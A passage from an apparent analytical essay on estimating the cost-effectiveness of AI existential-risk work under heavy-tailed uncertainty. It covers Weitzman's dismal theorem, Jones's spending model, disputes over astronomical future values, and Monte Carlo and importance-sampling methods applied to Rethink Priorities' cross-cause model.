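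Weitzman had anticipated this reply. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), he accepts that real prices are finite and that the infinity is easy to remove, but he objects that the result then depends on how the analyst removed it. The figures of 33%, 83% and 98% support his objection, since all three come from models with finite prices.

Nordhaus also doubted that the tail was heavy enough. Using data on falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he estimated a tail index of 4.2 for declines of more than about 15%. For declines of more than 70%, the index was 2.4, with a wide margin of error. He calculated that, with an index of 3, the price would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. But these declines were national disasters, and the rest of the world could help a country recover, so they are weak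 evidence about a global disaster.

Another criticism concerns the assumed beliefs about s. Millner points out that another standard rule for representing ignorance gives probabilities that fall exponentially with s. He says this makes the tail thin, and it does make the tail of ln C lighter than a power law. In the normal model, however, the price grows as the exponential of s², faster than these probabilities fall, so the average is still infinite. The average is finite only if the probability of a large s falls about as fast as the tail of a normal distribution, or if s has an upper limit.

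### Policy and savings

The theorem gives the amount of present consumption that society would give up to send the first unit to the future. If that amount is infinite, it follows only that society should send something. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that future consumption will be zero, and that otherwise the future will be so rich that an extra unit is worth nothing. With η = 2, the best amount to send is about 1% of present consumption. With that 1% guaranteed, an extra unit in the bad case is worth about 10,000 times as much as one today. Because the bad case has only a 1 in 10,000 chance, the expected value of sending another unit is about the same as that of keeping it.

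*Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* (Horowitz and Lange, 2014) concludes that society should devote only a finite amount of resources to protection against climate change. *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (Anthoff and Tol, 2021) found a tail heavy enough for the theorem in one of three climate models, and summarises Horowitz and Lange's result as a failure of the theorem in general equilibrium. Weitzman's calculation holds everyone's savings fixed. If future consumption were so valuable, people would save and invest more until its price became finite, and this would also protect the economy from collapse.

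Millner objects that this argument requires a safe way to send consumption to the future, which may not exist if a catastrophe can destroy whatever people have saved. In his extension, spending on emissions cuts can only change the probabilities of different temperatures. If consumption is inversely proportional to the temperature rise raised to the power γ, the expected loss is finite only when the tail index of temperature is above γ(η − 1). A common climate model has γ = 2, and one simple theory of warming gives a tail index of 1, so η must be below 1.5. Weitzman's later estimate of γ is about 6.7, which would require η to be below 1.15.

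Policy therefore solves the problem only if it makes the tail light enough. An intervention that prevents the same fraction of catastrophes of every size leaves the tail index unchanged, however large the fraction. Likewise, an AI safeguard that works well against moderate accidents but poorly against the worst ones may leave most of the expected loss.

Nordhaus also suggests testing how much the tail matters by repeating the analysis, ignoring only events rarer than 1%, then 0.1%, then 0.01%, and checking whether the answer levels off. For the example programme, the cost per life is $89 without the top 1% of values at stake, $41 without the top 0.1%, $29 without the top 0.01% and $25 without the top 0.001%. The answer levels off, but a funder who would pay at most $30 per life has to decide whether to believe in cases with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

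### Counting only people now alive

Millner's last objection is that a catastrophe changes how many people exist, which a formula for average consumption leaves out. Estimates for AI risk usually count lives, so anyone making one has to decide whose lives to include.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) includes only people now alive in his main estimate. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's gross domestic product per person (about $85,000).

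In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction, which can occur once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Spending a share x of income leaves a risk of

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the part of it that spending could remove, and a measures how effective the spending is. The person chooses x to balance the consumption they give up against a better chance of living out their remaining years.

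| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of that removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk occurs | 10 | 5 to 20 |

In the baseline, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn uniformly from the ranges in the table. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was low or spending was ineffective. Because every input has a modest upper limit, no rare case can dominate the average.

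However, Jones's inputs do not seem to support spending on this scale. In the baseline, spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, or a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but it costs $85,000. The discrepancy appears to arise because the model compares the value of life with one year's sacrifice, although the spending continues for ten years. If all ten years are counted, the same equations give optimal spending of zero at a risk of 1%, 8.3% of GDP at 5% and 15.8% at 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At those levels, his case for large spending holds without counting anyone not yet born.

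In the published model, including one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. It also raises the optimum at a 1% risk from zero to about 5% if the sacrifice is counted for all ten years. Multiplying the baseline value of life by a thousand would raise that optimum to about 60%, and multiplying by a million to about 96%. As Horowitz and Lange argued for climate change, the budget is finite even when the value at stake is enormous, because spending cannot exceed income, but the benefit per dollar has no upper limit.

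### Counting the far future

Estimates that include everyone who might ever live can reach about 3 × 10^39 lives saved per dollar. A critic of such estimates calculated this figure from other people's inputs to dispute it. The calculation assumes that each dollar lowers the risk of extinction by 2.17 × 10^(−13) and that the value of the future is log-uniform between 10^23 and 10^54 lives. The upper limit is the number of lives if all the resources of the reachable universe support digital people. The mean of this distribution is 10^54 divided by ln(10^31), or 1.4 × 10^52 lives, which is multiplied by the reduction in risk per dollar to give the result.

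The estimate depends almost entirely on the upper limit. Under one proposal, civilisation would wait until the universe is colder, when computing would take less energy. This could raise the limit by a factor of 10^30. The estimate would then be about 1.5 × 10^69 lives per dollar, even though the intervention is the same.

The critic's main objection is to the multiplication. It assumes that when an intervention makes extinction less likely, the probability removed from extinction is spread over all other futures, including the astronomically valuable ones, in proportion to how likely they already were. He expects most of it to go to futures only slightly better than extinction, such as one in which humanity dies out a little later. He notes that the measured effects of interventions in areas such as global health fade within decades or centuries, and asks for evidence that any intervention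 has lasting effects.

Defenders of the multiplication reply that if a new danger had a 1% chance of ending the universe at once and otherwise did nothing, removing it would restore exactly 1% of the expected value of the future, however large that was. They also compare the present to infancy, since birth takes up a tiny fraction of a life but preventing a death at birth can add decades to it. The critic accepts the arithmetic of the first case but thinks such a danger would be practically impossible to remove. One defender answers the demand for evidence by saying that we are bad at measuring very long-term effects, so their absence from the data is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

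The two sides disagree about what happens after extinction is prevented. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. It will survive (1 − r)/r more centuries on average. Removing the risk for this century alone raises the average to 1/r, a gain of exactly one century, whether r is 10% or one in a million. With 10 billion people living a hundred years each, that is 10 billion lives.

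If the risk is instead 10% in this century and one in a million in each later one, removing this century's risk adds about 100,000 centuries, or 10^15 lives. The benefit is therefore astronomical only if the danger is temporary. Defenders call the present a "time of perils" and expect the risk to fall to almost nothing afterward.

### Is 10^70 lives much less likely than 10^50?

The same disagreement arose over Rethink Priorities' model, which by default excludes value more than a thousand years from now. One user objected that this would undervalue work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10^20, because surviving the time of perils could be worth the equivalent of 10^70 happy human lives.

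A sceptic replied that, with 10 billion people alive at a time, humanity would have to survive for 10^60 centuries to reach 10^70 lives, which would require an extinction risk of no more than about 10^(−60) per century. He argued that people notice how many lives are at stake but not how small the probability of reaching that number may be. If the number of future lives follows a power law with α = 1, the probability density at x is proportional to 1/x². The density at 10^70 is then 10^40 times lower than at 10^50, so treating the two as about equally likely would be a huge mistake.

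Density is the probability per additional life, though, and there are far more possible numbers of lives around 10^70 than around 10^50. At α = 1, the chance of exceeding 10^70 is 10^20 times lower than the chance of exceeding 10^50, which exactly offsets the larger number of lives, so every order of magnitude adds the same amount to the mean. If the smallest possible future has 10^10 lives, raising the limit from 10^50 to 10^70 increases the mean by about 50%. With a log-uniform distribution over the same range, it multiplies the mean by about 7 × 10^19. The sceptic mentioned the log-uniform distribution as an alternative to the power law, but objected that its upper limit would be arbitrary and would largely determine the result.

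Defenders think it plausible that a technologically mature civilisation would be almost immune to extinction and have a population far larger than 10 billion, so that it would need much less time to reach 10^70 lives. On this view, a single event, getting safely through the next few centuries, would make all the largest futures possible, so defenders do not derive the probability of a vast future from either distribution. Someone who gives even a 1% chance to a future of 10^70 lives has a mean of at least 10^68, whatever they believe about smaller futures.

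The sceptic can keep the largest futures from dominating the mean only by giving them a probability that shrinks at least as fast as their size grows. That requires near certainty that no civilisation can make itself safe for so long, and no evidence about the next few centuries could justify that. But the defenders' 1% has no better support, since nobody has seen a civilisation last even a million years. Both sides accept that far-future effects could also change the value of work on present problems. The model leaves out these effects of helping people now, which is why the defender who proposed 10^70 lives did not think that reducing existential risk was really 10^20 times as valuable.

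## Running the simulation, and why plain sampling fails

The model in that dispute also had trouble with averaging. Rethink Priorities published it in November 2023 as the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a web tool for comparing work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users choose a distribution for each uncertain input, and the program runs a Monte Carlo simulation with 150,000 draws. It reports the results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000, where one DALY is one lost year of full health.

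### How the model simulates an AI project

Many estimators account for failure by discounting a project's calculated benefit, so a 30% chance of failure cuts it by 30%. Rethink Priorities instead simulated success or failure at random in each draw. A success receives the full calculated value, and any other outcome counts as zero or as a loss. This shows how often the money achieves nothing, which the organisation needed for its work on risk aversion.

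For an AI project, a draw works roughly as follows:

1. The program decides whether the project has any effect and, if so, whether it lowers or raises the yearly risk of catastrophe over the next few decades.
2. It decides whether a catastrophe happens in that period with the project and without it. In most draws the answer is the same either way, and the project has no value.
3. If the project does prevent or cause an extinction, the program works out how many years humanity would otherwise have lasted and how fast it would have spread through space.
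4. It converts these figures into years of human life gained or lost, and compares them with the project's cost.

Within the default horizon of 1,000 years, the Earth's capacity limits the population. If users extend the horizon, people eventually settle other star systems, expanding at a constant speed in every direction. Rethink Priorities found that the value of preventing extinction then depends mostly on the speed of expansion and the time until extinction.

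The settled volume grows with the cube of both the expansion speed v and time, so adding up the population over every year until extinction at time T gives a total proportional to v³T⁴. Expanding ten times as fast makes the future a thousand times as valuable, and lasting ten times as long makes it ten thousand times as valuable.

Moderate uncertainty about v and T therefore produces extreme uncertainty about the total. Suppose v and T are independent and lognormal, and each has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 2.7 of its median. The logarithm of the total then has a standard deviation of about 3, the same as for the value at stake in the example programme. If the factor is ten instead of 2.7, the standard deviation is 7.

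### A mean that changed sign

When users allowed a long future, the average of 150,000 draws often changed sign from one run to the next. According to Rethink Priorities, the average settled only after billions of draws. With inputs the team found plausible, existential risk projects then had the highest expected value of the three areas in the long term.

One reader asked whether the program was dividing by something that could be zero, since only that had made signs change in his own simulations. A developer of the model replied that the cause was population growth. Small differences in the growth rate could have a huge effect over 50,000 years, so the most extreme draw would set the sign of the average. If projects backfire in a quarter of cases, he expected about a quarter of runs to have a negative mean.

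Another commenter thought the simpler explanation was that the intervention has an effect in very few draws. If it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction, a run of 150,000 draws might include between zero and three in which it works. In every other draw, the program multiplies the value of the future by zero.

Which explanation matters more depends on the project. The model's default small AI project lowers the risk of extinction by 1 to 55 in a million. At those rates, 150,000 draws contain an average of 0.15 to 8 averted extinctions, which fits the commenter's account.

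The default large project costs at least $8 billion and makes a difference more often. One user who ran it recorded no effect in more than 99.6% of draws, which leaves up to 600 draws with an effect. If those draws all had similar values, they would be enough to get the sign right almost every time, so for a project like this, a change of sign has to come from a few draws with enormous values, as the developer said. Even in that user's run, the middle 99.9% of draws contributed only 27 of the mean 154 DALYs per $1,000.

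### How many draws a rare event needs

Suppose an event has probability p and a simulation makes n draws. The event occurs np times on average, with a standard deviation of about √(np). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error:

relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 occurrences, however rare the event is. If p is 1 in 100,000, as in the example programme, that takes 10 million draws.

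Backfire makes the average harder to estimate. Let b be the share of occurrences that are backfires. Successes and backfires partly cancel in the mean, which is multiplied by 1 − 2b, but not in the variance, because a squared loss is positive. With b at 25%, the mean halves and the relative error doubles, so the simulation needs four times as many draws for the same relative error. With b at 45%, it needs a hundred times as many.

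The last ingredient is the value at stake, which differs from one occurrence to the next. Let c be its standard deviation divided by its mean. The number of draws needed for a relative error of ε is then

n ≈ (1 + c²) ÷ (p × (1 − 2b)² × ε²)

For the example programme's lognormal value at stake, with σ = 3, 1 + c² equals e^(σ²), or about 8,100.

| What the program draws at random for the example programme | Draws for a 10% relative error |
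|---|---|
| Whether it decides the outcome (always for the better) | 10 million |
| Whether it decides the outcome, and whether it backfires | 40 million |
| Both of these, and the value at stake | 324 billion |

The spread in value increases the number of draws needed far more than backfire does. In the Rethink Priorities model, some of that spread would remain even if the speed of expansion and the yearly risk of extinction were known exactly, because the date of extinction would still be random. With a constant yearly risk, the average square of T⁴ is 70 times the square of its average, so the simulation needs 70 times as many draws as it would for a fixed value.

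A run of 150,000 draws is far too short for the example programme. On average, it contains 1.5 draws in which the programme decides the outcome. In 22% of runs there are no such draws, so the estimate is exactly zero. About 58% of runs give a positive estimate and 19% a negative one. Among runs with at least one such draw, about a quarter give a negative estimate, as the developer predicted.

The positive estimates are usually much too low. A run with one success, at the median value of 1 billion lives at stake, gives an estimate of about 6,700 lives saved, while the true mean is 450,000. Only about 9% of runs produce an estimate at or above the true mean.

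Longer runs reduce the relative error slowly, from about 180% with a billion draws to 57% with 10 billion. A computer that made 10 million draws a second would take nine hours to reach 10%, which is feasible for a formula this simple. But if σ were 4 instead of 3, the same precision would take more than a year. Soon after the launch, the developers of the Rethink Priorities model said they were preparing an update that would let users run billions of draws, which had required them to make the program more efficient. Rearranging the calculation so that fewer draws are wasted usually takes less computing time than adding draws.

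### Unpredictable outcomes and unknown averages

Rethink Priorities took the need for billions of draws as evidence that "we have little ability to predict the actual value" of any single intervention. It added that the expected value was still knowable, since the average eventually settled.

The inference is only partly right. It is easy to predict that the example programme will make no difference, and that prediction is correct 99,999 times out of 100,000. The variance is high because the exceptions are so large, and nobody can tell in advance whether this programme will be one of them.

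The number of draws needed is also a poor measure of how predictable the outcome is, because it depends on how someone codes the simulation. If the simulation draws only the value at stake and multiplies it by the net probability of 1 in 200,000, a 10% relative error takes about 810,000 draws instead of 324 billion. The beliefs and the expected value are unchanged, and the programme's actual result is just as hard to predict.

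An outcome can also be unpredictable even when its mean is known exactly. A lottery ticket with a 1 in 10 million chance of winning $20 million has a mean payout of $2, which is the probability multiplied by the prize. Estimating that mean to within 10% by simulation would take a billion tickets.

The mean of an AI risk estimate is uncertain for a different reason: nobody knows the inputs. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on this research, Clatterbuck (2024) of Rethink Priorities said that much of the value of existential risk work comes from "the very long tail of the possibilities". She asked how confident she could be that a project's chance of making a difference was one in a million rather than one in 100,000 or one in a billion. Her estimates depended on the answer, and she had no information about it. For the example programme, changing the chance from one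 in 100,000 to one in a billion would raise the cost per life from $22 to about $220,000.

The value at stake is at least as uncertain. Clatterbuck also presented calculations by her colleague Arvo Muñoz Morán, in which the future was 110 million times as valuable assuming cubic growth and a temporary period of danger as it was assuming constant growth and constant risk.

### Correlations the model leaves out

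The Rethink Priorities model generally draws each input independently. The organisation warned that correlations it had not modelled could reverse its ranking of causes. For example, if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space, the expected value of existential risk work might be "massively negative".

In the example programme, even a small correlation of this kind can reverse the sign of the expected effect. Suppose that in the top 0.135% of cases, which supply half of the mean value at stake, the programme backfires 90% of the time it decides the outcome, instead of 25%. The overall share of backfires rises only from 25% to 25.09%, but the expected effect changes from 450,000 lives saved to 135,000 lives lost.

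A simulation that draws backfire and value independently would miss this however long it ran, converging on 450,000 lives with an ever smaller margin of error. Even a simulation that included the correlation would produce one of the decisive cases only about once in 74 million draws, so a run of 150,000 would almost certainly look the same as before.

Backfire and fast expansion could conceivably be linked, since both might depend on how powerful AI becomes, but nobody has measured such a link. Rethink Priorities thought that treating the inputs as independent might be the best available choice until someone proposed a specific correlation. That is a reasonable starting point, but it means the sign of the result depends on an assumption about extreme cases that the team had not been able to check.

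The team had hoped to supply default inputs that reflected the best evidence and expert opinion, but could not agree on them. One of the developers told users to put very little trust in the defaults. The organisation also noted that the edges of a distribution can be somewhat arbitrary. This matters because, even for less speculative projects, results too extreme to fit on its charts could account for a large percentage of the expected value.

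### The model's successor

In 2024, Clatterbuck recommended the 2023 model to her audience as a way to explore how uncertain assumptions change the results. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) announced a new cross-cause model that builds on the same research. The new model allocates real donations between charitable funds, including one for AI safety, and its first distribution came to more than $700,000, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* update.

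The new model estimates each fund's cost-effectiveness separately for six time periods and eight attitudes to risk. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* page reports "thousands to millions" of simulations behind each fund's estimates, but no Monte Carlo error. Readers can't judge the precision from the number of simulations alone. With a million draws, the relative error for the example programme would be about 9% if the simulation multiplied by the probability of success, and about 5,700% if it drew successes and failures at random. The error would be smaller for estimates that ignore the distant future, and some of the model's scenarios do this by stopping at roughly 100 years.

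It is also unclear how much of the uncertainty the new model simulates. The methodology page describes assigning probability distributions to all inputs when assessing long-run impact. But Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* page states that most inputs are currently point estimates (single values). The two statements may refer to different parts of the model. A point estimate adds no Monte Carlo error, but it can shift the mean considerably, as using the median value at stake did for the example programme. Rethink Priorities plans to add more distributions and is still preparing a detailed sensitivity analysis.

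### Monte Carlo error in other recent models

Several other models from 2025 and 2026 avoid the problem because of how they are built. Jones ran 10 million simulations of spending on AI risk, and each result is a share of income between 0 and 1. The standard error of the 8.1% average therefore cannot exceed 0.01 percentage points, which is far too small to affect his conclusions.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 post, introduces a calculator for the value of one additional early-career researcher. Under inputs that its author considers very conservative, the researcher's work is worth a few million dollars a year in donations to effective global health charities. The calculator estimates that about 90 billion people are at stake, assuming a 2% extinction risk per generation, 3.3 billion births per generation and a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent.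 That figure comes from a formula, so it has no Monte Carlo error, but the author warns that the results are very sensitive to some unknown parameters.

Another model from 2026 compares general work on AI alignment with work on making aligned AI good for animals. It estimates that the animal work makes 1.7 times as much progress per dollar, with a 90% interval from 0.22 to 5.1. The author says the numbers will change slightly on each run, but not by how much. The variation should be small, because estimating the mean of a lognormal distribution with that interval to a relative error of 10% takes only about 150 draws.

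The model is this stable partly because it leaves out the rare event in which extra funding tips the alignment problem from unsolved to solved. A first attempt modelled the chance of that event, which is what a funder cares about, but the mathematics became awkward. The published version instead gives every dollar an equal share of the credit for a solution. This makes the average easy to compute, but the answer depends on the assumption that progress is proportional to spending.

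## Rearranging the calculation and using importance sampling

The example programme needs 324 billion draws because nearly all of them simulate futures where the programme makes no difference. An estimator can avoid most of this waste by using formulas where they exist and simulating only the rest. For the rest, importance sampling can concentrate the draws on the cases that contribute to the mean.

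### Taking the small probability out of the simulation

One commenter on the Rethink Priorities model suggested using all 150,000 draws to estimate the value of avoiding extinction, and separately calculating the chance of avoiding it. For the example programme, that chance is a net 1 in 200,000, so the simulation only needs to draw the value at stake.

The number of draws needed falls from 324 billion to about 810,000. No longer simulating whether the programme matters reduces it by a factor of 100,000, and no longer simulating backfire reduces it by another factor of four. With 150,000 draws, the relative error falls from about 14,700% to 23%.

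Conditional Monte Carlo replaces a random outcome in each draw with its average, given everything else in that draw. This keeps the overall mean the same and cannot increase the variance.

The estimator can multiply the net probability by the mean value at stake only if the two are independent. Otherwise, it has to multiply them within each draw. In the earlier example, the programme backfires 90% of the time when more than 8 trillion lives are at stake. The estimator multiplies each value it draws by 1 in 100,000, and then by 0.5 if the value is below that threshold or by −0.8 if it is above. About 23 million draws are enough to estimate the true mean, a loss of 135,000 lives, with a relative error of 10%. Simulating the outcomes as well would take 3.6 trillion draws.

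The same approach works when a project changes a yearly risk. Suppose a project lowers the yearly risk of extinction from 0.2% to 0.1999% for 30 years. The chance of surviving the period is e^(−30r), where r is the yearly risk, so the project raises this chance by about 1 in 35,000. We can calculate this figure directly by subtracting one survival chance from the other, while a simulation would need millions of draws to find it.

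Formulas can also replace random draws for part of the value at stake. In the Rethink Priorities model, the value of a long future grows roughly with T⁴, where T is the time until extinction. If the yearly extinction risk r is constant and there is no time horizon, the average of T⁴ is 24/r⁴. Using that average instead of drawing a random extinction date avoids the 70-fold increase in draws that the random date would otherwise cause.

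### Numerical integration

The example programme needs no simulation, because the mean of a lognormal distribution has an exact formula. When there is no formula, a computer can often add up value times probability over a grid of points. For the programme's value at stake, 33 points evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale are enough to keep the error below one part in a trillion.

The grid has to extend far into the tail, so those 33 points run from 5 standard deviations below the centre to 11 above it. A grid that stopped at the 99.9th percentile would miss 46% of the mean, even though it would look complete on a chart of the distribution.

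Grids also require much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Six inputs that the program cannot treat separately, with 33 points each, produce 1.3 billion combinations. The number of draws a simulation needs depends on the variance of the result and does not automatically rise with the number of inputs.

Another user asked Rethink Priorities why it simulated the result when a direct calculation seemed possible. A developer answered that simulation places fewer limits on how the model can change, and that some parts, such as the time until extinction across several periods of risk, would be hard to calculate directly.

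Michael Dickens, who helped build the model as a contractor, had wondered the same thing during development, but the team lacked the time. After the launch, he added exact and numerical methods to a copy of Squigglepy, a software library for uncertain quantities. The exact simplifications were fairly easy, but numerical integration was much harder because a general tool has to accept any distribution a user might choose, which creates many special cases. His code passed a wide range of tests, but he did not try to run the full model on it, because much of the model's code treated every distribution as a list of random draws and would have taken a long time to rewrite.

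### Drawing from a different distribution

Importance sampling keeps the simulation but changes how often it draws each case. Consider the lottery ticket with a 1 in 10 million chance of winning $20 million. A program could draw a win half the time, which is 5 million times too often, and divide each win by 5 million. Every win then counts as $4 and every loss as zero, so the average is still $2. Reducing the relative error to 10% then takes 100 draws instead of a billion.

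In general, suppose X has probability density p(x) and an estimator wants the mean of f(X). They choose another density q(x), called the proposal, make n draws from it, and calculate

estimate = (1/n) × the sum of f(X) × p(X)/q(X) over the draws

The ratio p(X)/q(X) is the weight. If the proposal q produces a value ten times as often as p does, the weight divides that value's contribution by ten. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every value that contributes to the mean.

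The variance of the estimate depends on how much f(X) × p(X)/q(X) varies from draw to draw. If f is never negative, there is a proposal for which it does not vary at all:

q(x) = f(x) × p(x) ÷ μ

Here μ is the mean being estimated. Substituting this proposal into the formula gives exactly μ for every draw, so a single draw would be enough. The proposal cannot be used directly because it contains μ, which is unknown. In *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) recommends looking for a proposal close to it.

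For a lognormal value at stake V, the perfect proposal has a simple form. Let y be the logarithm of V, with mean m and standard deviation σ. The density of y is proportional to e^(−(y − m)²/(2σ²)), and the perfect proposal multiplies this by V, which is e^y. Adding the exponents and completing the square gives

y − (y − m)²/(2σ²) = m + σ²/2 − (y − m − σ²)²/(2σ²)

The last term describes a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of m + σ². The perfect proposal is therefore the original lognormal with its log-mean raised by σ². The other two terms, m and σ²/2, add up to the logarithm of the mean of V.

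For the example programme, σ² is 9, so the proposal's median is e^9, or about 8,100, times the original median of 1 billion lives. That is 8.1 trillion lives, and outcomes above that level contribute half of the original mean. A draw at that level has a weight of 1/90, and multiplying 8.1 trillion by this weight gives the original mean of 90 billion lives.

The shift does not have to be exact. Raising the log-mean by s instead of σ² gives a single weighted draw a variance of (e^((σ² − s)²/σ²) − 1) times the squared mean.

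| Increase in the log-mean | Median of the proposal (lives) | Draws for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 1 billion | 810,000 |
| 3 | 20 billion | 5,400 |
| 6 | 400 billion | 170 |
| 9 | 8.1 trillion | 1 |
| 12 | 160 trillion | 170 |
| 18 | 66 quadrillion | 810,000 |
| 21 | 1.3 quintillion | 890 million |

A proposal centred 20 times too low or too high still needs only 170 draws. But a proposal centred far enough above the right value does worse than plain sampling, because the rare draws from the middle of the original distribution get enormous weights.

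Importance sampling is most useful when it follows an exact calculation. In the case where backfire becomes common above 8 trillion lives, the estimate still needed 23 million draws after the effect of success and backfire was calculated exactly within each draw. Also drawing the value at stake from the shifted lognormal reduced that to about 1,900.

### Why the standard method fails for heavy tails

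Exponential tilting, the usual way to build a proposal, multiplies the original density by e^(θx), for some positive θ, and rescales the result so that its total probability is 1. Tilting a normal distribution moves its mean and leaves its spread unchanged.

The rescaling is impossible with a heavy tail because, for any positive θ, the factor e^(θx) grows faster than the density falls, so the total is infinite. Deo and Murthy (2021), in *Achieving Efficiency in Black-box Simulation of Distribution Tails with Self-structuring Importance Samplers*, note that this rules out most conventional methods for lognormal and power-law tails.

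For a single quantity, the remedy is to tilt its logarithm, which means multiplying the density by a power of x. This produced the shifted lognormal. For a Pareto distribution, it lowers the tail index, α. With α = 1.2, the density falls as x^(−2.2), and multiplying by x makes it fall as x^(−1.2), which corresponds to a tail index of 0.2. If the smallest possible value is 1, the weight is 6/x, so every draw multiplied by its weight equals 6, the exact mean.

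Plain sampling of this distribution has infinite variance, but someone who knows the distribution can avoid the problem with importance sampling, even if the proposal is imperfect. For example, a proposal with a tail index of 0.3 needs 33 draws for a 10% relative error. The variance is still infinite unless the proposal's tail index is below 2(α − 1), which is 0.4 here.

With α of 1 or less, the method cannot work, because the perfect proposal would require dividing by an infinite mean.

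### Proposals that create infinite variance

A proposal whose tail is too light can give an estimate infinite variance even when plain sampling would have worked well. Extreme values appear too rarely, and when one does appear, its weight is huge.

A Pareto distribution with α = 3 has a finite variance, and plain sampling estimates its mean to a relative error of 10% with about 33 draws. Importance sampling from a Pareto distribution with α = 4 instead makes the variance of the estimate infinite. In the example programme, if an analyst correctly centres the proposal at 8.1 trillion lives but reduces its log standard deviation from 3 to 2, hoping to focus the draws, the variance also becomes infinite, as it does for any log standard deviation of 2.12 or less.

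Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed limiting the weights by taking some of the draws from the original distribution. If a tenth of the draws come from it, the proposal's density is never less than a tenth of the original density, so no weight can exceed 10.

This protection adds few draws when the proposal is good. Mixing 10% of the original lognormal into the perfect proposal for the example programme raises the number of draws needed from 1 to about 8. If the proposal is bad, at most 8.1 million draws are needed, by Owen's bound on the variance, which is ten times as many as with plain sampling. But the bound depends on the variance under plain sampling, so if that variance is infinite, as with α = 1.2, capping the weights does not guarantee a finite variance, and the estimator still needs a proposal with a heavier tail.

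### When the rare event can happen in several ways

A proposal can also sample one kind of important case heavily and another too rarely. Glasserman and Wang give examples in which a standard importance sampler performs worse than plain sampling, or even has infinite variance, because the rare event can occur in more than one way.

Backfire creates this risk in AI estimates. Suppose a simulation draws the value at stake from the perfect proposal, but its proposal for whether the example programme succeeds or backfires selects backfire in only one draw in 10,000. About 90% of runs of 1,000 draws contain no backfire and give an estimate of 675,000 lives saved, instead of the true 450,000. Most of the other runs contain one backfire with a very large weight, and give an estimated loss of about 1.6 million lives. The average over many runs is correct, but someone who runs the simulation once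 will probably get an answer that is 50% too high.

Automatic methods for choosing a proposal can fail in the same way. Owen used one to estimate the chance that at least one of two independent normal variables is more than six standard deviations above its mean. After each round of draws, the method moved the proposal towards large values of one variable. It missed the cases where the other was large, so its estimate was about half the true probability.

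The remedy is a mixture with a separate component for each way the event can happen. Owen's examples are a bridge with several failure modes and an electrical grid that can fail in about 5,000 ways. But a modeller can add components only for the failures they know about, so the mixture will omit any way an AI project could backfire that nobody has thought of.

Making every input more extreme is a risky alternative, because a few draws can end up with much of the weight. Owen simulated a ten-task software project that takes about 18 days on average, and estimated the chance that it takes more than 70. Quadrupling the average length of every task made delays common, but a single draw out of 10,000 carried 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that directly determined the finishing date worked much better. With 200,000 draws, this method estimated the probability at 3.2 in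 100,000, with a relative error of about 1% and a variance about 1,200 times lower than with plain sampling.

### One big jump

Some estimates add up many heavy-tailed losses, such as the annual losses from ten kinds of AI accident. Since a very large total usually comes from a single enormous loss, a good proposal should produce one enormous loss and leave the others ordinary. Hult and Svensson (2009), in *On Importance Sampling with Mixtures for Random Walks with Heavy Tails*, study samplers that draw the losses one at a time:

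1. If the running total already exceeds the threshold, draw the next loss from its original distribution.
2. If it does not, usually draw from the original distribution, but sometimes draw a loss large enough to cover nearly all of the remaining distance to the threshold.
3. If the total is still below the threshold when only one loss remains, draw a loss that takes it over.
4. Weight the total by the density of the whole sequence under the original distribution, divided by its density under the sampler.

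With ten losses, the first has a 1 in 10 chance of being the large one. If it is not, the second has a 1 in 9 chance, and so on, so each is equally likely to be the large one. The large loss in step 2 needs to cover only "nearly all" of the distance because smaller losses may cover the rest. If the sampler required the large loss to cover the full distance, it would too rarely produce sequences in which the smaller losses are needed, and it would give those sequences very large weights.

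Hult and Svensson prove that samplers of this kind have bounded relative error, so the number of draws needed for a given precision does not grow without limit as the threshold rises. They also cite a proof that changing the original distribution's parameters in the same way for every loss cannot achieve this. The sampler has to account for how close the running total is to the threshold.

Calculating part of the probability exactly can reduce the error further. Asmussen and Kroese's method draws every loss except the last. It then calculates the chance that the last loss is the largest and the total exceeds the threshold, and multiplies that chance by the number of losses, since any of them could be the largest. Hult and Svensson tested the methods on a sum of five Pareto-type losses with α = 1, which had a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold. With 10,000 draws, the relative error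 was about 1% and 0.03% for the two mixture samplers and 0.003% for Asmussen and Kroese's method. Plain sampling would have a relative error of 316%.

Estimating the size of extreme losses is harder than estimating their probability. Hult and Svensson (2009), in *Efficient Calculation of Risk Measures by Importance Sampling*, added ten Pareto-type losses and estimated the average total in the worst 1 in 100,000 cases. The scaling sampler creates large losses by multiplying ordinary draws by a large number, while the conditional sampler draws them directly from the tail. They made 10,000 draws with each method and repeated the experiment 100 times.

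| Result | α = 3 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 154.7 | 2,008 |
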